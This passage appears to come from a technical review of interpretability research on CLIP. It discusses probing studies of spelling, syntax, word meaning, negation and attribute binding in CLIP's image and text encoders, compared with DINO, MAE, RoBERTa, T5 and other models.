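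Suppose an early layer confuses "horse" with "house" and a later layer separates them. A test of meaning would improve even if the later layer represented nothing but letters. Karki and colleagues test this case directly. For 90 Caltech-256 categories they chose an unrelated word that differs by one letter, such as "house" for "horse" and "noose" for "goose". For each photograph they computed

$$\Delta=\cos(E_{\mathrm{word}},E_{\mathrm{photo}})-\cos(E_{\mathrm{neighbour}},E_{\mathrm{photo}})$$

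where the vectors $E$ represent the picture of the correct word, the picture of its spelling neighbour and the photograph. In the early and middle layers, all three models gave both words similar cosines. In CLIP's deepest layers, the cosine with the correct word fell less than the cosine with its neighbour, so $\Delta$ grew. DINO and MAE showed no such separation.

This answers part of the objection. A photograph of a horse contains no letters, so the encoder cannot match it to "horse" rather than "house" just because one spelling looks more like the photograph. It must have associated the spelling with the animal. But it could have memorised this association for each word separately, without representing how "horse" relates to "pony". $\Delta$ could also increase because the encoder distinguishes spellings better, since an encoder that confuses "horse" with "house" cannot link only one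 of them to horses. Testing transfer with synonyms, such as a photograph of a sofa and the words "sofa" and "couch", would address Wang and Ma's question more directly.

The two studies also disagree less than they may seem to. Wang and Ma find clear signs of meaning in the last few layers. Karki and colleagues find transfer after a depth of 0.9 and accept that spelling contributes substantially in earlier layers.

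### Letters, grammar and categories of words

Pictures of words can also show whether the encoder groups words by something other than spelling. Karki and colleagues trained probes on the following tasks, in which each word appeared as a separate image:

| Property | What the probe predicts | Number of words | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Whether the word contains a given letter | 200 for each letter | 50% |
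| Length | One of four ranges from 3 to 14 letters | 1,200 | 25% |
| Grammar | Noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 800 | 25% |
| Category | One of ten, such as animal, fruit or tool | Up to 500 | 10% |
| Concreteness | Abstract or concrete | 1,000 | 50% |

A longer word is usually wider, so a probe could predict its length without recognising any letters. To correct for this, Karki and colleagues replaced each word with a plain rectangle in the same style and position, with a width proportional to the number of letters, and subtracted the gain on rectangles from the gain on words. Suppose a probe for length reaches 85% on words and 55% on rectangles. The gains are 60/75 = 0.80 and 30/75 = 0.40, so the corrected gain is 0.40. The correction is conservative, since an encoder that represented both width and letters perfectly would get a corrected gain of zero. Because abstract words tend to be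 longer, Karki and colleagues also applied the correction to concreteness and matched the lengths of abstract and concrete words.

In CLIP, information about letters and length appeared early, grammar peaked at intermediate depths, and category and concreteness became most readable about 90% of the way through the network. DINO and MAE represented letters and length well but grammar and meaning much less well. In CLIP, information about meaning rises at the same late depths as transfer, which supports the view that the last layers do more than separate spellings.

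The category task is the most relevant to Wang and Ma's objection. Each word appears in only one picture, so the probe is tested on words it wasn't trained on. To classify "goat" as an animal, the probe has to use something that "goat" shares with "horse" and "dog", and their spellings have little in common. Spelling does help with some categories, though, since a probe that learns "-berry" from "strawberry" can correctly classify "blueberry" as a fruit.

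Spelling cues are a bigger problem for grammar and concreteness. Many English adverbs end in "-ly", and many abstract nouns end in "-ness" or "-ity". Rectangles remove width as a cue, but not these endings. Karki and colleagues also tried shuffling the labels, which reveals general faults in the procedure but does not remove spelling cues. The missing comparison is with a classifier that receives only the letters of each word. If it did as well as the probe on CLIP's states, the probe's success would not be evidence that those states encode meaning.

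To test grammar, Karki and colleagues also used words that can belong to several parts of speech. They circled the word in a picture of a five-word phrase, so the probe could not rely on the word alone. The trend was similar, which makes it less likely that word endings alone explain the results.

### Counting, size and direction

Karki and colleagues next asked whether the link extends from single words to short descriptions. They made pictures from photographs of 20 kinds of fruit and used cosine similarity to match them with rendered phrases such as "3 apples", "tiny orange" and "apple right of banana". Top-1 accuracy was low for all three types of phrase, but CLIP's rose well above chance in its deepest layers. CLIP did best on number, followed by size and then direction. DINO and MAE stayed near chance.

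Chance is too low a baseline for this test. There are 80 combinations of fruit and number, so a random choice is right 1.25% of the time. But an encoder that recognises apples and ignores how many there are would be right 25% of the time, by choosing at random among "1 apple", "2 apples", "3 apples" and "4 apples". For direction there are 1,520 combinations, so a random choice is right 0.07% of the time. An encoder that recognises both fruits and ignores their arrangement would be right 12.5% of the time, by choosing at random among eight phrases. One of the other seven phrases is also a true description, since an apple to the right of a banana means a banana to the left of an apple.

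Results above chance therefore don't show that CLIP represents number or position. That would require the encoder to choose correctly among phrases about the same fruit. The different numbers of combinations also make it hard to tell how much worse CLIP is at direction than at number, although Karki and colleagues point out that earlier studies found CLIP weak on direction too.

### Larger models without captions

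Models trained without captions can develop some transfer between written words and photographs if they are large enough and train on enough images. Karki and colleagues compared DINO models with 300 million, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The two smaller models were trained on the same 2 billion images, and the largest on 8 billion. Going from 300 million to 2 billion parameters mainly improved recognition of letters and word length, and word recognition still declined in the deepest layers. The largest model still recognised words in those layers and was the first DINO model to show clear transfer between words and photographs. It also did much better on the meaning tasks and the spelling-neighbour test. These improvements might come from its size, its larger training set or both.

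Training on images with more text helped less. Karki and colleagues tested 2-billion-parameter DINO models trained on filtered collections, one of which kept 50.3% of the images and another only 1.3%, mostly documents, charts and tables. Filtering prevented the late decline in word recognition and modestly improved transfer, but the results remained well below those of the 7-billion-parameter DINO model and CLIP.

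DINO can perhaps learn the link from pictures that contain both a word and its object. Its training makes different crops of a picture produce similar outputs. If one crop contains the word "bananas" on a market sign and another contains the fruit, the model is trained to produce similar outputs for both. Such pairs are probably rare, which would explain why the model needs so many images.

The largest DINO model has no text encoder, so transfer between photographs and pictures of words cannot by itself show that an image encoder agrees with a text encoder. This is also true for CLIP, because Karki and colleagues present the word "horse" to the image encoder as pixels and so compare two image-encoder states. Those states could resemble each other at a depth of 0.9 while both were still far from the text encoder's vector for "horse". Finding the depth at which CLIP's two encoders agree would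 require comparing the image states at each layer with that text vector.

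## What probes find in the text encoder

Most probing studies of language models use the hidden states of individual words, but CLIP takes its text vector from the end-of-text token alone. A probe on CLIP's word states can therefore score poorly even when CLIP matches captions to images well.

### What a word state has to contain

Like patch tokens in the image encoder, words affect CLIP's output only through attention. No attention block follows layer 12, so the loss doesn't constrain that layer's output at word positions, and whatever a probe finds there is a by-product. At earlier layers, a word's state must contain any information that later positions need from it, but only until attention has copied that information to them.

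CLIP also never predicts the next word. GPT-2 has to track grammar at every position because grammar restricts which words can follow. CLIP only has to tell one caption from the others in its batch, and the words "dog" and "beach" usually identify a caption regardless of their order. Whole captions may also be a slow way to learn single words. *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which matching images with sentences taught word meanings less efficiently than either matching images with single words or training on text alone.

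The attention mask imposes a stricter limit on probes because it hides later words. In "The horse raced past the barn", "raced" is the main verb, but in "The horse raced past the barn fell", it describes the horse and "fell" is the main verb. CLIP computes the same state for "raced" in both sentences at every layer, so any probe on that state must give the same answer for both. BERT-style models don't have this limit because each word can attend in both directions.

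### The dependency probe

In *Seeing Syntax*, Dumpala, Arps and colleagues (2024) tested how much grammatical structure a probe can recover from the word states of CLIP and other text encoders. They used dependency trees, which link each word to its head (the word it depends on) and label the link with a relation. In "a cat chases a dog", "chases" is the root, with "cat" depending on it as its subject and "dog" as its object. Each "a" depends on the noun after it as its determiner.

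The probe, DepProbe, consists of two matrices. Let $h_i$ be the state of word $i$ at one layer, averaged over the word's tokens if it has several. The matrix $L$ predicts the relation $r_i$ between the word and its head:

$$p(r_i = k) = \mathrm{softmax}(L h_i)_k$$

The matrix $B$ maps the states into a smaller space, usually of at most 128 dimensions, in which the distance between two words should equal the number of links between them in the tree, $d_{\mathrm{tree}}$. For a sentence of $N$ words, training minimises

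$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_{\mathrm{tree}}(i,j)-\lVert B h_i - B h_j\rVert\,\Big|$$

In the example, the two occurrences of "a" are separated by four links, so $B$ has to place them far apart even though they are the same word. It would get every distance right by placing the words at equal intervals along a line, in the order "a", "cat", "chases", "dog", "a". To assemble a tree, the method starts with the word most likely to be the root according to $L$ and works outwards.

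Dumpala and colleagues trained the probe on about 10,800 sentences from the English Web Treebank, which distinguishes 37 relations, and tested it on about 1,600 others. Label accuracy is the share of words given the correct relation. The unlabelled attachment score is the share attached to the correct head, and the labelled attachment score is the share with both correct. If the probe attaches every word in "a cat chases a dog" correctly but labels "dog" as part of a compound noun, the label accuracy and the labelled score are both 80%, and the unlabelled score is 100%. If it also attaches the second "a" to "chases", the unlabelled score drops to 80% and the labelled score to 60%.

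The table compares CLIP's text encoder with RoBERTa, a BERT-style model trained to fill in masked words, and FLAVA, a vision-language model trained both to fill in masked words and to match images with texts. All three have twelve layers.

| After layer | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, labelled attachment | 33.0 | 39.6 | 37.9 | 26.3 | 21.2 | 17.3 |
| RoBERTa, labelled attachment | 34.5 | 62.0 | 65.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 53.7 |
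| FLAVA, labelled attachment | 32.3 | 51.5 | 56.9 | 60.8 | 57.0 | 48.6 |
| CLIP, label accuracy | 64.9 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 71.8 | 67.2 | 59.3 |

The values for layers 0, 6 and 12 come from the paper's main comparison. The values for the other layers come from a fuller table, whose figures differ slightly from the main comparison where the two overlap.

CLIP's attachment score and label accuracy both rise at first. The attachment score peaks at layer 2 and label accuracy at layer 3, a relative depth of 0.25. Measurements at only layers 0, 6 and 12 miss the early rise in the attachment score, which falls steadily across those three layers, while label accuracy is highest at layer 6. Label accuracy stays above its initial value until layer 10. Its largest drop between neighbouring layers is from layer 11 to layer 12, where it falls from 63.2% to 59.3%. This fits with CLIP never using the word states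 after layer 12.

Layer 0 is a useful baseline because its states contain only the word and its position, not the rest of the sentence. Scores for RoBERTa and FLAVA nearly double from this baseline. CLIP's scores are below it from layer 5 onwards, so CLIP's layers must be making some information that was readable at layer 0 harder to read.

Results for determiners suggest that the information lost in CLIP's deeper layers includes word order. The CLIP probe attaches 53.0% of determiners to the correct noun at layer 0, 18.1% at layer 6 and 10.7% at layer 12, while RoBERTa's figures are 56.0%, 84.0% and 75.2%. The CLIP probe still labels 95.1% of determiners correctly at layer 6, but recognising "the" as a determiner requires only the word's identity, whereas choosing its noun also depends on the positions of both words. The CLIP probe also often attaches a preposition to the noun before it,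 although the treebank always attaches it to the noun after. For relations between content words, even the labels are often wrong. At layer 6, the CLIP probe labels only 55.6% of objects correctly, compared with 83.6% for RoBERTa.

Neither overfitting nor the size of CLIP's states explains its low scores. At layer 6, CLIP scores almost the same on the training sentences (26.4%) as on the test sentences, so the probe has not overfitted. CLIP's states have 512 numbers to RoBERTa's 768, but MiniLM, a small BERT-style model, reaches 68.0% at layer 6 with only 384. The probe also does not depend heavily on familiar combinations of words. On grammatical but nonsensical sentences, the layer 6 score falls to 23.0% for CLIP and 60.1% for RoBERTa. Dumpala and colleagues leave open the possibility that CLIP would do better on captions than on web text like their training sentences, which average 18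 words.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the dependency probe on CLIP, but later work on language models helps interpret its results. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same treebank and found that probes do worse on dependencies that link distant words or lie deep in the tree. Distance alone can't explain CLIP's results, because determiners are usually very close to their nouns. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) standardises the states before fitting a similar probe, which would be worth trying on CLIP too.

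*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that attachment scores typically peak in the middle layers of language models but do not explain how well the models do on targeted grammar tests. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence about how CLIP behaves unless other tests give similar results.

### Objective, pooling or attention mask

CLIP differs from RoBERTa in its training objective, in reading out a single position, and in its attention mask. Dumpala and colleagues tested other models that share some of these features, with the following labelled attachment scores:

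| Text encoder | Attention | Training | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Earlier words only | Image matching | 33.0 | 26.3 | 17.3 |
| FLAVA | Both directions | Image matching and masked words | 32.3 | 60.8 | 48.6 |
| MiniLM | Both directions | Imitation of BERT | 34.4 | 68.0 | 60.2 |
| Sentence-MiniLM | Both directions | MiniLM, then sentence meaning | 34.0 | 57.6 | 22.8 |
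| CLIP with XLM-RoBERTa-base | Both directions | Masked words, then image matching | 22.6 | 35.9 | 15.7 |

FLAVA's high scores show that training a model to match images with texts doesn't prevent it from representing grammar in its word states. Dumpala and colleagues attribute these scores to the masked-word objective, which is plausible, since filling in a missing word often requires knowing its grammatical role. But FLAVA's text encoder, unlike CLIP's, also lets each word attend to the words after it, so comparing the two models does not separate the effect of the objective from that of the attention mask.

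Sentence-MiniLM is MiniLM trained further to represent each sentence's meaning as one vector. This training used no images and kept attention bidirectional, yet the probe's score for grammar at the last layer fell from 60.2% to 22.8%. A larger pair, RoBERTa-large and its sentence version, shows a similar drop, from 50.0% to 20.0% at layer 24. Training for one vector per sentence is therefore enough to make grammar hard to read from late word states. The effect probably doesn't depend on reading out a single token, because sentence encoders of this type usually average their word states.

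The text encoder in the CLIP model with XLM-RoBERTa started from a pretrained masked-word model and then trained on five billion image-text pairs. Its tokens can attend in both directions, but its last-layer score is still slightly lower than the original CLIP's. This is further evidence that the causal mask is not the main cause of the poor final scores.

The mask might still explain why CLIP's scores are so low in the early and middle layers. With XLM-RoBERTa, the score rises from layer 0 to layer 6, and a 24-layer version reaches 39.6% at layer 12 before falling to 14.6% at the end. But these models had learned grammar before they were trained on images, so their higher scores in the middle layers could come from that pretraining rather than the lack of a mask. To separate the two explanations, one could train a CLIP text encoder from scratch without the mask, or apply the dependency probe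 to GPT-2, which has the mask but is trained to predict the next word.

Dumpala and colleagues conclude that neither more parameters nor more data improves CLIP's grammar. This seems right at the last layer, but at layer 6 a ViT-B/32 model trained on two billion pairs scored 32.1%, compared with 26.3% for the original, which was trained on 400 million. They also report that the text encoders of ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 perform alike, but their layer 12 results are identical to two decimal places on all five measures, which looks like a copying error.

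### Word and sentence meaning

A text encoder can score poorly on grammar and still represent meaning well. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*, compared CLIP's text encoder with the smallest GPT-2, which has nearly the same architecture and the same attention mask. They gave each model one word at a time, between start and end markers, and checked whether the cosine similarities between the words' hidden states agreed with human similarity ratings.

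For 65 pairs of nouns, the rank correlation between CLIP's word states and the ratings reached 0.88 at layer 8 and fell to 0.70 at the last layer. GPT-2's best result was 0.44. On 3,500 pairs of verbs, the best results were much closer, at 0.30 for CLIP and 0.21 for GPT-2. CLIP's word states did best between layers 4 and 9 on all five word tests.

The end-of-text token, by contrast, did best on the noun pairs at the last layer, with a correlation of 0.73. For pairs of whole sentences, its agreement with human ratings also improved up to the last layer, again reaching 0.73, while GPT-2 never exceeded 0.45. The average cosine similarity between the end-of-text states of different sentences fell from 0.98 in the early layers to 0.25 in the last, so the states become easier to tell apart as they incorporate information from the words.

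GPT-2 is at a disadvantage in this comparison. It did not learn to summarise a sentence in its end marker. In its last layer, the five largest entries account for more than 97% of a word state's length, compared with 39% for CLIP, which makes cosines between GPT-2 states uninformative. Wolfe and Caliskan note that CLIP still does better in nearly every case against published GPT-2 results that correct for such entries. These tests also can't show how much the causal mask limits the encoder, because an isolated word has no later words to attend to and the end-of-text token can attend to everything.

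*On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders* (Chen, Chen et al., 2023) compared four CLIP text encoders with BERT and RoBERTa on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The CLIP encoders averaged between 71.1 and 73.6, and the other models between 81.9 and 87.2. The gap was largest on CoLA, where a model must judge whether a sentence is grammatical. CLIP's answers had a correlation of 0.28 to 0.34 with the correct ones, compared with 0.58 for BERT-base. On the sentiment of film reviews, where single words often reveal the answer, CLIP's smallest text encoder was right 90.5% of the time and BERT-base 92.2%. These results agree with those of the dependency probe, but do not depend on recovering a syntax tree from word states.

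CLIP does better than text-only models at judging whether two captions describe the same picture. Chen and colleagues took pairs of captions from a photo collection and measured how well each model's similarity scores predicted whether both came from one image. The rank correlation was 0.44 to 0.45 for CLIP, 0.40 for BERT-base and 0.44 for RoBERTa-large. CLIP's training is well suited to this task because it pulls every caption of an image towards the same image vector, but its advantage over the largest text-only model is still small.

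They also connected each text encoder to a frozen generator of faces through a trained linear map. A CLIP model then scored how well the generated faces matched their descriptions, giving the following averages:

| Source of the text states | Match with the description |
|---|---|
| Random vectors | 22.13 |
| BERT and RoBERTa | 22.41 |
| CLIP text encoders | 22.63 |
| Real photographs | 25.21 |

The differences are statistically significant, but even CLIP's text states cover only about a sixth of the distance from random vectors to real photographs. Chen and colleagues argue that using CLIP as the judge is fair because the linear map was never trained on CLIP's scores. Those scores may still be biased towards features that CLIP's text encoders represent, so human ratings would be more convincing.

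### Turning text states into pictures

A dependency probe can only report the relations in its treebank. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, used the image generator of a text-to-image system as a readout for intermediate text states, which requires neither labels nor a candidate list. Such a generator starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture while attending to the text states at all positions. If $H_\ell$ contains the states of all tokens after layer $\ell$, including the padding that fills up short prompts, the lens produces the picture

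$$I_\ell = \mathrm{Diff}(\mathrm{LN}(H_\ell))$$

where LN is the text encoder's final layer normalisation and Diff is the generator. Without the normalisation, the pictures were meaningless.

Toker and colleagues applied the lens to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a 24-layer text encoder from OpenCLIP, and Deep Floyd, which uses T5, a language model trained only on text. They produced four pictures for every fourth layer, and human annotators and GPT-4V answered questions about the pictures, such as whether a dog was visible or had the right colour.

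Most published findings are about T5. A single object usually appeared between layers 4 and 16, an object with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and two coloured objects between layers 20 and 24. "A cow" was complete by layer 8, and "A pink snail and an orange donut" only at layer 24. For "A cake on a cloud", the cake and the cloud both appeared early, but layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced a cake with clouds as frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts".

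CLIP's pictures also became correct later for more complex prompts. With two coloured objects, CLIP tended to produce both objects before both colours, whereas T5 often produced the colours first. For rare animals, T5 went from a generic animal to a mammal and then to the right species, while CLIP's first meaningful picture already looked much like the final one. The difference for rare animals was seen only by inspecting examples, since the curves for the two models are similar.

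The clearest comparison is between captions where the head noun (the one the other noun depends on) comes first, as in "a dog on a beach", and captions where it comes second, as in "a city bus". Toker and colleagues sampled 40 captions of each type and recorded which noun's object appeared at an earlier layer. For some captions, both objects appeared at the same layer.

| Text encoder | Position of the head | First noun earlier | Second noun earlier |
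|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | First | 50.8% | 33.9% |
| T5 | Second | 35.5% | 51.6% |
| CLIP | First | 58.4% | 23.8% |
| CLIP | Second | 54.9% | 27.9% |

T5 tends to produce the head first wherever it appears in the caption, while CLIP tends to produce whichever noun comes first. Toker and colleagues suggest that the training objective may be responsible, because T5 was trained on a language task and CLIP was not. Another possible explanation is CLIP's mask, which lets every position from the first noun onwards carry information about that noun, but only positions from the second noun onwards carry information about the second. The samples are also small. If the four pictures for a caption mostly agree, each percentage has a standard error of about eight points, so the difference between the two types of caption in T5 could be partly due to chance.

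### What the image generator contributes

The generator learned to produce images from the text encoder's final output, so the Diffusion Lens can misrepresent intermediate layers, just as the logit lens can. Toker and colleagues prefer the final normalisation to a trained map because a trained map could add information of its own. This is a sound precaution, but the generator is also a large trained model that has learned which things usually go together, so it could add information too.

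For the prompt "A black bird and a green bear", for example, the generated bear was black at every layer. Toker and colleagues suggest that the model associates "black" with "bear", since black bears are a kind of animal. This association could come from the text encoder or the generator. Either could also explain why correct combinations appear late. The generator attends to every position, so it may take "pink" from one token and "snail" from another and combine them itself. A correct picture therefore doesn't prove that any single text state represents a pink snail. Mixed-up colours may also come from the generator rather than the text encoder.

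The main results also include only prompts for which every last-layer picture was right, which guarantees success at the end. Among the failures for prompts with one coloured object or a simple relation, about 80% had a correct picture at some earlier layer. Either the later text layers damaged a good representation, or the generator happened to draw the right thing from a less complete one. Giving the same text states to a second generator, or using a linear probe for the object's colour at the same layers, would help distinguish these cases.

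### How information reaches the end-of-text token

The Diffusion Lens cannot show when the end-of-text token acquires a concept, because the generator also reads all the other positions. The most direct evidence comes from *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024). They ran CLIP's text encoder on pairs such as "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes", then reran the "some" sentence with the state at one layer and position replaced by the corresponding state from the "no" sentence. For example, if a photograph of giraffes has a similarity score of 30 with the "some" sentence and 26 with the "no" sentence, a replacement that lowers the first score to 27 reproduces three quarters of the effect of "no".

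In the clearest results, almost all of the effect came from the position of "no" up to layer 3. At layer 4 it moved to the last two positions, the full stop and the end-of-text token. These contributed about equally up to layer 7, and the end-of-text token dominated from layer 8 on. An attention head in layer 4 attends from the full stop to "no", which would explain the move.

CLIP's dependency scores peak at layers 2 and 3, just before the move. Nobody has tested whether the move causes word states to lose their structure, and the timing doesn't establish this, because attention copies information without deleting it from its source. The negation results come only from the 153 of 490 examples that CLIP got clearly right. CLIP chose the correct sentence in 68.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and the heads that attend to "no" did so equally when CLIP was wrong.

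It remains unknown whether information about objects, colours and relations reaches the end-of-text token by the same route as information about "no". In captions without a full stop, it can't pass through the full stop's position. Wolfe and Caliskan's similarity tests show that the end-of-text state improves with depth, but not which concepts it gains at which layer. In "a red dog and a white cat", the state of "dog" can already include "red" before the end-of-text token attends to it. In "a dog that is red", the causal mask prevents "dog" from attending to "red", so CLIP has to combine the two at a later word or in the end-of-text token itself. Researchers could locate this step by probing the end-of-text token at each layer on both kinds of caption, and then swapping its states as Quantmeyer and colleagues did.

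## Why a trained probe can succeed where image-text matching fails

A probe may recover from CLIP's image vectors that the dog in a picture is red and the cat white, even though CLIP scores a caption with the colours swapped as highly as the correct one. Both the probe and CLIP's matching compute weighted sums of the entries of an image vector. The probe learns its weights from labelled examples, while matching takes them from the text encoder.

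### The lens as a linear probe

Let $h$ be the class token's state at some layer, $t$ the text vector of a candidate and $P$ the final projection. Here $P$ multiplies the state from the left, as Gandelsman and colleagues write it, so it is the transpose of the matrix $W$ in the earlier lens formulas. Leaving normalisation aside, the candidate's score is

$$t\cdot(Ph) = (P^{T}t)\cdot h$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe with weights $P^{T}t$. Radford and colleagues likewise describe CLIP's text-derived classifier as a logistic regression without a bias term. On this view, each training batch is a new classification task with 32,768 categories, each defined by one caption and containing one image.

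The final layer normalisation complicates this only slightly. With $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as in the earlier formula for this step, the score becomes

$$(\gamma\odot P^{T}t)\cdot\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + t\cdot P\beta$$

This is a linear probe on the standardised state, with a fixed offset for each candidate. Dividing by the vector's length afterwards does not change the ranking.

The final projection of ViT-B/16, like that of ViT-B/32, sends at least 256 independent directions to zero, and only a trained probe can use what the state holds along them. For any text, the weights $P^{T}t$ are orthogonal to all of these directions, so a change along one of them can affect the text scores only slightly, through the normalisation. ViT-L/14 also loses at least 256 directions, because its projection maps 1,024 dimensions to 768. The text encoders of ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 have square projections,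 which need not lose any directions.

Some of the directions that survive the projection may also be of little use. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) proposes that part of the joint space carries no meaning, and reports that removing low-variance directions raised the average cosine similarity between images and their captions. That increase does not necessarily improve matching, since the similarity of mismatched pairs could rise too.

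### A three-dimensional example

Suppose hidden states have three entries and the projection drops the third:

| Photograph | Hidden state | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Dog by day | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Cat by day | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Dog at night | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Cat at night | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1) |

A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) gives day photographs a positive score and night photographs a negative one, so it classifies all four correctly. The two dog photographs have identical projected vectors, as do the two cat photographs, so the lens must give the same answer for both photographs in each pair. With "day" and "night" as candidates, it is right on two of the four, which is chance. Rewording the candidates can't help, because the joint space no longer contains the information that separates day from night.

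Now suppose the projection keeps all three entries, and the text vectors for "day" and "night" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The lens labels every dog image "day" and every cat image "night", so its accuracy is still at chance. This time the projected image vectors contain the day/night information, but the text vectors are zero in the entry that holds it. A matrix that maps the two text vectors to (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) would make all four answers correct without changing the image encoder.

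A linear probe can also fail, even if the state contains the information it needs. Suppose a state has two entries, each 1 or −1, and the label depends on whether they are equal. No linear classifier can get more than three of the four possible states right. Multiplying the two entries gives 1 if they are equal and −1 if they are not, so a readout that can multiply can classify all four correctly.

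### Trained probes and text-derived classifiers

With plenty of labels, trained probes usually do better than text-derived classifiers. Radford and colleagues compared the two on 27 datasets, and the text-derived classifier was 10 to 25 percentage points less accurate on most of them. The difference was three points or less on only five datasets, all easy enough for both methods to exceed 90%. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) also reports results for both methods, and the table combines some figures from the two studies.

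| Study | Task | Text-derived classifier | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues | ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| Radford and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 88.4% | 99.2% |
| Radford and colleagues | Sentiment of sentences shown as images | 67.9% | 80.5% |
| Koishigarina and colleagues | ImageNet | 56% | 75% |
| Koishigarina and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 65% | 80% |
| Koishigarina and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 95% |

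The accuracy of a text-derived classifier can be a misleading measure of what a state contains. On the digits, the probe reaches 99.2%, while the text-derived classifier reaches 88.4%, which is lower than the 92.5% of a logistic regression on raw pixels. CLIP has kept the information about the digits, but in a form that their text vectors do not pick out well.

With few labels, the probe's greater freedom becomes a disadvantage. On 20 datasets, Radford and colleagues found that a probe needed about four labelled images per category to match the text-derived classifier's average accuracy. The number needed on individual datasets ranged from less than one to an estimated 184, with a median of 5.4 and a mean of 20.8. On ImageNet it was 16, which for 1,000 categories and a state of width 1,024 means fitting about a million parameters to 16,000 photographs. Radford and colleagues describe their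 standard probes as reading the state before the final projection, so these probes could even use directions that no text-derived classifier can use.

Radford and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that a text names the category directly, while a probe has to learn it from examples. A single training photograph of a dog on a beach fits the categories "dog", "beach" and "sunny day" equally well. They also tried to combine the methods by penalising a probe's weights for differing from the text-derived weights. The best penalty was often so strong that the probe's weights hardly changed.

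Even when trained on all the labels, a probe can owe part of its advantage to peculiarities of its training set. The ImageNet probe, for example, scored 9.2 points higher than the text-derived classifier on ImageNet and 5.8 points higher on ImageNetV2, whose creators closely followed ImageNet's collection procedure. It scored 2.8 points lower on sketches of the same categories and 4.7 points lower on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic and other renditions.

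### Which colour belongs to which object

The gap between the methods is widest for binding, the task of representing which attributes belong to which object. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue cube and a red sphere. An encoder that records only which colours and shapes are present therefore represents both pictures identically.

Several studies had concluded from matching tests that CLIP behaves this way. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared images with their captions and with rearranged versions of those captions, and described vision-language models as behaving like bags of words. Other researchers, including Lewis and colleagues in 2024, used captions that mention only one object. Koishigarina and colleagues consider this second test unfair. They argue that "yellow cube" might match a picture of a yellow sphere and a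 red cube better than "yellow sphere" does, because it mentions something from both objects. But this argument already assumes that CLIP scores colour and shape separately, which is the failure the test was meant to detect.

Koishigarina and colleagues repeated the test with swapped captions on rendered scenes and then examined each encoder separately. CLEVR scenes contain simple shapes in eight colours. PUG:SPAR scenes contain two animals, but the left one is always blue or grass-textured and the right one red or stone-textured, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. The researchers created PUG:SPARE to remove this link. For each kind of object, such as cubes, they trained one linear probe on image vectors and another on text vectors to predict that object's colour or texture. No combination of two objects occurred in both the training and the test scenes. These are the test results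 for ViT-L/14:

| Dataset | Choosing between correct and swapped caption | Image probe | Text probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% |

CLIP's score on the caption test is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its matching barely uses the binding, although both output vectors contain it. The 256 directions lost in the projection cannot explain this, because the probes use vectors from the joint space, after the projection.

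The probes' results are less far above chance than the paper suggests. Koishigarina and colleagues give a chance level of 12% for eight colours, but a probe that knows both colours in the scene and guesses which one belongs to the cube does much better. On PUG:SPARE, where the two colours always differ, it would be right half the time. On CLEVR, where the two objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight, it would be right about 56% of the time:

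$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{7}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = 0.56$$

A stricter control used encoders trained from random weights to name the colours in a CLEVR scene without assigning them to objects. The same kind of probes, fitted to these encoders, reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so even these encoders retained some binding that their training did not require. CLIP has a clear advantage for images, at 96%, and a smaller one for text. The captions were also very regular, with each colour directly before its object, which is a much simpler pattern than the grammar that the dependency probe failed to recover from CLIP's late word states.

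As the number of objects in the CLEVR scenes rose from two to ten, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%, while that of the text probes stayed above 80%.

In another experiment, a linear classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Its accuracy exceeded 80% in scenes with up to 35 objects, while caption matching and an untrained CLIP encoder both performed at chance. Exact counting could also solve this task without binding, because the red sphere makes the spheres outnumber the green objects by one. But CLIP counts poorly, so this explanation is unlikely for scenes with many objects.

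### Correcting the match with one matrix

If the two encoders represent binding in different directions, a linear map between the directions should repair the matching. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this by leaving both encoders unchanged and multiplying each text vector $v$ by a trained matrix $A$ before comparing it with the image vector $u$:

$$\text{score} = u\cdot(Av)$$

The matrix started as the identity and had 589,824 parameters for ViT-L/14. Training used CLIP's contrastive loss, with swapped captions as additional wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing the correct caption over the swapped one rose to 95% on CLEVR, 97% on PUG:SPAR and 94% on PUG:SPARE.

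The probes' weights also support this explanation. On the three datasets, the cosine similarity between image-probe and text-probe weights was only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 before the correction, and 0.75, 0.78 and 0.65 after it. The modality gap seems to matter less, since on CLEVR it grew slightly while matching improved.

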